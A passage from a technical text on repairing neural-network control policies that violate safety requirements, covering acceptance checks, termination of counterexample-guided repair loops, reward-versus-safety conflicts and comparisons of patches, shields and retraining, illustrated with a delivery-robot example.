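A small model is therefore useful for finding possible faults but not sufficient for debugging. An engineer who finds a suspicious decision in the small model can look for the same decision in the full environment and simulate what follows. Even if no suspicious decisions turn up, the engineer still needs to test the policy on inputs that the small model leaves out. For a convincing test of Gross's claim, researchers would train several policies in a large environment, debug them in a small model, and count how many of the faults they found also appear in the large environment and how many the small model missed.

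## Deciding whether the repair is good enough

A repair is good enough when the system that will actually run meets every requirement and still does its job. The same acceptance procedure works for a patch, a retrained network and a shield:

1. Freeze the environment model, its labels and the requirements before the repair starts.
2. Rebuild the whole induced chain from the initial state, using the network together with any patch or shield.
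3. Check every requirement on the new chain, including those that the original policy already met.
4. Compare task performance with the original policy, for example the probability of reaching the goal and the expected time.
5. List every decision that has changed, and inspect those outside the states that the engineer intended to change.

Checking only the old counterexample would be quicker, but almost any repair passes that test. The delivery robot's counterexample is the path s0, s2, crash. Once the robot stops driving fast in s2, this path has probability 0 or close to it, whatever the robot does instead. In the earlier variant where the robot detours to an unfamiliar state, the path also disappears, but the unsafe probability rises from 0.112 to 0.132.

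The third step includes requirements that the repair did not target, because meeting one requirement is little evidence of meeting another. In Gross's taxi experiments, two language models each wrote three networks that completed two jobs with probability 1. Four of the six also met the requirement never to carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel, but the other two met it with probability 0.

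Last, the engineer queries both the old and new policies in every state of either chain, then uses the avoidable-risk formula with the new policy's actions and expected visits to calculate the exact contribution of each change. Suppose an engineer wanted the robot to slow down in s2, but after retraining it drives slowly everywhere. The change in s2 lowers the unsafe probability by 0.080 and adds 0.80 minutes to an average delivery. The change in s3 lowers the probability by 0.016 and adds 0.08 minutes, while the change in s1 lowers it by 0.006 and adds 1.20 minutes. The unintended change in s1 therefore causes more than half of the delay and adds very little safety.

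Where the changes occur matters more than how many there are. Two of Gross's networks chose an optimal action in only about 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

### Why a repair loop may never end

If the check fails, the engineer finds a new counterexample and repairs the policy again. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) examines whether such a loop always ends. Its counterexamples are single inputs for which a model gives a forbidden output, such as a slightly altered image that a classifier mislabels. In each round, a verifier finds the input with the worst violation, and a repair step adjusts the model until its outputs are acceptable for all the inputs found so far. The loop stops when the verifier finds no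 violation.

| Model | Inputs that the requirement covers | Does the loop always end? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | bounded region with flat sides | yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron | box | yes |
| Neural network | bounded region | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded region | no |
| Any model, if the verifier returns the first violation it finds | any | no |

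The two positive results also assume that the requirement on the output is linear. In these cases, the verifier can always find a worst violation at a corner of the input region. A region has finitely many corners, and once the repair step corrects the output at a corner, it stays correct in every later round. With ten inputs, a box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, so the loop ends after at most 1,025 rounds.

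The choice of counterexample matters even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model outputs θ − x, and θ must be as close to zero as possible while keeping the output nonnegative for every x from 0 to 1. The solution is θ = 1. A verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, so one repair is enough. A verifier that stops at the first violation could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to correct the latest input, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

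If inputs are unbounded, the counterexamples can grow forever, and the parameters can diverge with them. In one example from Boetius and colleagues, a valid solution exists, but every round moves the parameter further from it.

These failures seem to be rare in practice. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks that recognise digits, control aircraft and predict collisions between particles, and found no practical disadvantage in stopping at the first violation. Stopping there was usually faster for the digit and aircraft networks, although it often took more rounds.

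A policy network normally has several layers and bounded inputs, so it belongs in the third row, where the question is open. The argument about corners doesn't apply because the worst violation can lie anywhere in the input region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and Leue give no general guarantee that their repair loop for reinforcement learning ends.

It is easier to prove that the repair loop will end if the environment model is finite. If the requirement only forbids certain actions in certain states, there can't be more possible counterexamples than states. The loop must then end, provided that each repair satisfies all the constraints collected so far, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

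### What a proof for probability bounds would need

The 2023 results don't cover requirements such as "crash with probability at most 0.05", because no single input violates a probability bound. With a bound of 0.1, for example, the delivery robot may drive fast in s2 or in s3, but not in both.

In a finite model, every deterministic policy that keeps all the decisions in a probabilistic counterexample violates the bound, so each counterexample rules out at least the current policy. A repair loop that never returns to a rejected policy must therefore end. The robot chooses between two speeds in each of three states, which gives eight policies. Four of them violate the bound of 0.05, so the loop ends after at most four repairs. For a neural network, a proof that the loop succeeds would also have to show that some setting of the weights avoids all the rejected policies and that training finds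 it.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves termination for one such loop, in which the agent can't observe the full state. The counterexamples are sets of paths whose total probability breaks the bound, and every safe policy must disagree with at least one path in each set. L*, an algorithm that learns finite automata, uses these disagreements to correct its policy. The loop ends because L* needs only finitely many corrections. Gradient descent on a neural network has no comparable guarantee.

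There are infinitely many stochastic policies, so ruling them out one at a time may never produce one that meets the bound. The robot meets the bound of 0.05 if it drives fast on at most 22.5% of its visits to s2. Suppose successive repairs lower this share from 100% to 65%, then 47.5%, then 38.75%, and so on towards 30%. The robot gets safer in every round, but its unsafe probability approaches 0.056 and never reaches the bound. A proof could exclude this case by showing that each round lowers the unsafe probability by at least a fixed amount. If that amount were 0.001, the repair would take at most 62 rounds.

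In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) limit the controller to finitely many possibilities, which guarantees that their repair method, ReachECO, terminates. ReachECO divides a continuous state space into cells and assigns one action to each. When the verifier finds a possible failure, ReachECO works backwards until it finds a point where a different action would prevent the failure. A solver then looks for a single controller that satisfies the constraints from all the failures.

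If the solver always finds such a controller when one exists, the procedure ends with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". The certificate means that no run can reach an unsafe state within the checked number of steps or, in some cases, ever. Every policy for the delivery robot can lead to a crash, so ReachECO would answer "unknown".

Without a proof, the engineer should limit the number of rounds. Gross allows five rounds of model checking and returns the best network that Storm has checked, which may not be the last one. Returning the best network is sensible in any repair loop, since a later round can undo an earlier improvement.

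### When the reward and the bound conflict

A loop can also oscillate because the policy that earns the most reward is unsafe. Ji and Filieri expect this when no reward-maximising policy meets the bound (see the section on retraining).

The delivery robot is in this position if it loses 1 point per minute and only 4 points per crash. From s2 onwards, it loses 2.1 points on average if it drives fast and 3.3 if it slows down in s2. Practice on counterexamples makes the robot slow down in s2, which lowers the unsafe probability to 0.032 and ends the practice. Ordinary exploration then makes it drive fast again, and the probability returns to 0.112.

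Forgetting during retraining can produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, the engineer can compare the highest reward any policy can earn in the model with the highest reward among policies that meet the bound. If the second is lower, more training of the same kind won't solve the problem, and the designer has to choose what to give up.

One option is to relax the bound. The fast policy would need a bound of at least 0.112, which means accepting a crash in about one delivery out of nine. Ji and Filieri also suggest limiting how often the agent can practise on the same counterexample, which favours reward over safety.

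The engineer can also accept less reward and choose the best policy within the bound. For the robot, the best deterministic one slows down only in s2 and loses 2.97 points per delivery instead of 2.49. The engineer can enforce this policy with a patch, or increase the crash penalty so that training also favours a safe policy. A stochastic policy that always slows down in s3 and drives fast on 42.5% of visits to s2 would lose only 2.78 points, but its unsafe probability would be exactly 0.05.

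The designer can also change the task. If staff dried the floor often enough that only 13% of deliveries crossed a wet stretch, instead of 40%, even the fast policy would meet the bound.

### Comparing the robot's repairs

The table shows the unsafe probability and the expected time until a delivery ends. The last column compares each row with the one above it:

| Policy | Unsafe probability | Expected minutes | Extra minutes per crash avoided |
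| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: always fast | 0.112 | 2.04 | – |
| Patch: slow in s2 | 0.032 | 2.84 | 10 |
| Shield or retraining: slow on wet floor | 0.016 | 2.92 | 5 |
| Always slow | 0.010 | 4.12 | 200 |

All three repairs meet the bound of 0.05. The patch in s2 is the fastest, but slowing down in s3 as well halves the remaining risk and adds only about 5 seconds per delivery. It therefore makes little sense to stop at the patch just because it meets the bound. Driving slowly everywhere adds another 72 seconds per delivery and prevents only six more crashes per 1,000 deliveries, so it is worthwhile only if a crash is worse than 200 minutes of delay.

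The third row alone doesn't favour a shield or retraining over a patch, because patching both s2 and s3 would produce the same behaviour. The methods differ in how reliably they produce that behaviour, what else they change, and what happens in states the model leaves out.

### Choosing a method

Kresse and colleagues compared local patches with retraining on an adaptive cruise control task, in which a car must not hit a slower car ahead. In the first comparison, they gave the repair methods the set of states from which a collision was unavoidable. ReachECO's patches changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour on average and took 2 seconds, including verification. Of two methods that retrained controllers on counterexamples, one changed 47.8% and took about 29 minutes, and the other changed 96.9% and took about 25 seconds. All three methods produced controllers that passed verification.

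In the second comparison, the methods were given only the set of states that counted as a collision. ReachECO changed 12.6% of the behaviour and its controllers still passed. Retraining for another 200,000 steps changed 41.4%, and none of the resulting controllers was completely safe even in simulation.

This is good evidence that retraining can change far more than the engineer intended. However, it comes from one task with five trained controllers per method, and ReachECO's controllers have a special design that makes them easy to verify and patch. The experiments tested worst-case safety, so they don't show which method meets a probability bound most efficiently.

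A patch is the best choice when a few states carry most of the avoidable risk and the running system can detect them. It is also useful when someone has to approve every change. Retraining is more suitable if the patch would have to list hundreds of similar states, or if the same mistake probably occurs outside the model. Retraining only works if the reward also favours the safe action, and the engineer should expect to find and correct unintended changes.

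A shield suits a network that is still learning, or a task where several acceptable actions remain after the risky ones are blocked. While the system runs, the shield needs a risk value for each available action. If the network will change after the check, the shield must also limit the risk of the whole run, because a simple threshold on each action doesn't guarantee the bound.

Changes in the environment can affect the choice between a shield and a local repair. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares the two by their task performance and total run-time overhead as new obstacles keep appearing. Total overhead is a better measure than the overhead of a single repair, because a shield adds computation at every decision, while a local repair adds most of its computation when the environment changes.

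For a large policy with one widespread mistake and a few isolated ones, it is often best to retrain the network to correct the widespread mistake, then patch the states that remain unsafe. A shield can provide a further safeguard if the system can handle the extra computation. The acceptance procedure should come after the last of these changes, since each one can alter which states the system reaches.

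### Signs of a false success

A repair that barely meets the bound can fail if the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. If the robot drives fast on 22.5% of its visits to s2, its unsafe probability is exactly 0.05 and the average delivery takes 2.66 minutes, which is 0.18 minutes less than with the patch. But if the chance of sliding from s2 to s3 is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the unsafe probability rises to 0.052, which exceeds the bound.

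The model checker also makes small numerical errors. Gross allowed for these by setting the required probabilities 0.0001 below the optimum. A result within that margin of the bound should count as undecided, and uncertainty about the environment usually requires a much larger margin.

Changing the model during the repair can make a policy pass without making it safer. If someone lowered the model's probability of a wet floor from 0.4 to 0.13, the original policy would meet the bound, but it would be safer only if the actual floor had also become drier. To detect such changes, the engineer can check the original policy in the final model, where its unsafe probability should still be 0.112.

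Sometimes the engineer has to correct an error in the model. The engineer then needs to check both the original and repaired policies again in the corrected model, because only the difference between those two results measures the effect of the repair. The same applies to Ji and Filieri's method, which updates its model from recorded runs before each round of practice. An improvement between rounds could come from a change in the policy, the model or both.

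A policy can also become safe by no longer attempting the task. For example, the robot that switches itself off in s2 completes only 58.8% of its deliveries. If switching off ends the run immediately, the average run takes 1.6 minutes, so this robot would be faster than every policy in the table and safer than all but the slowest. The engineer should therefore set the minimum probability of reaching the goal before the repair starts, so that it isn't chosen to justify the result.
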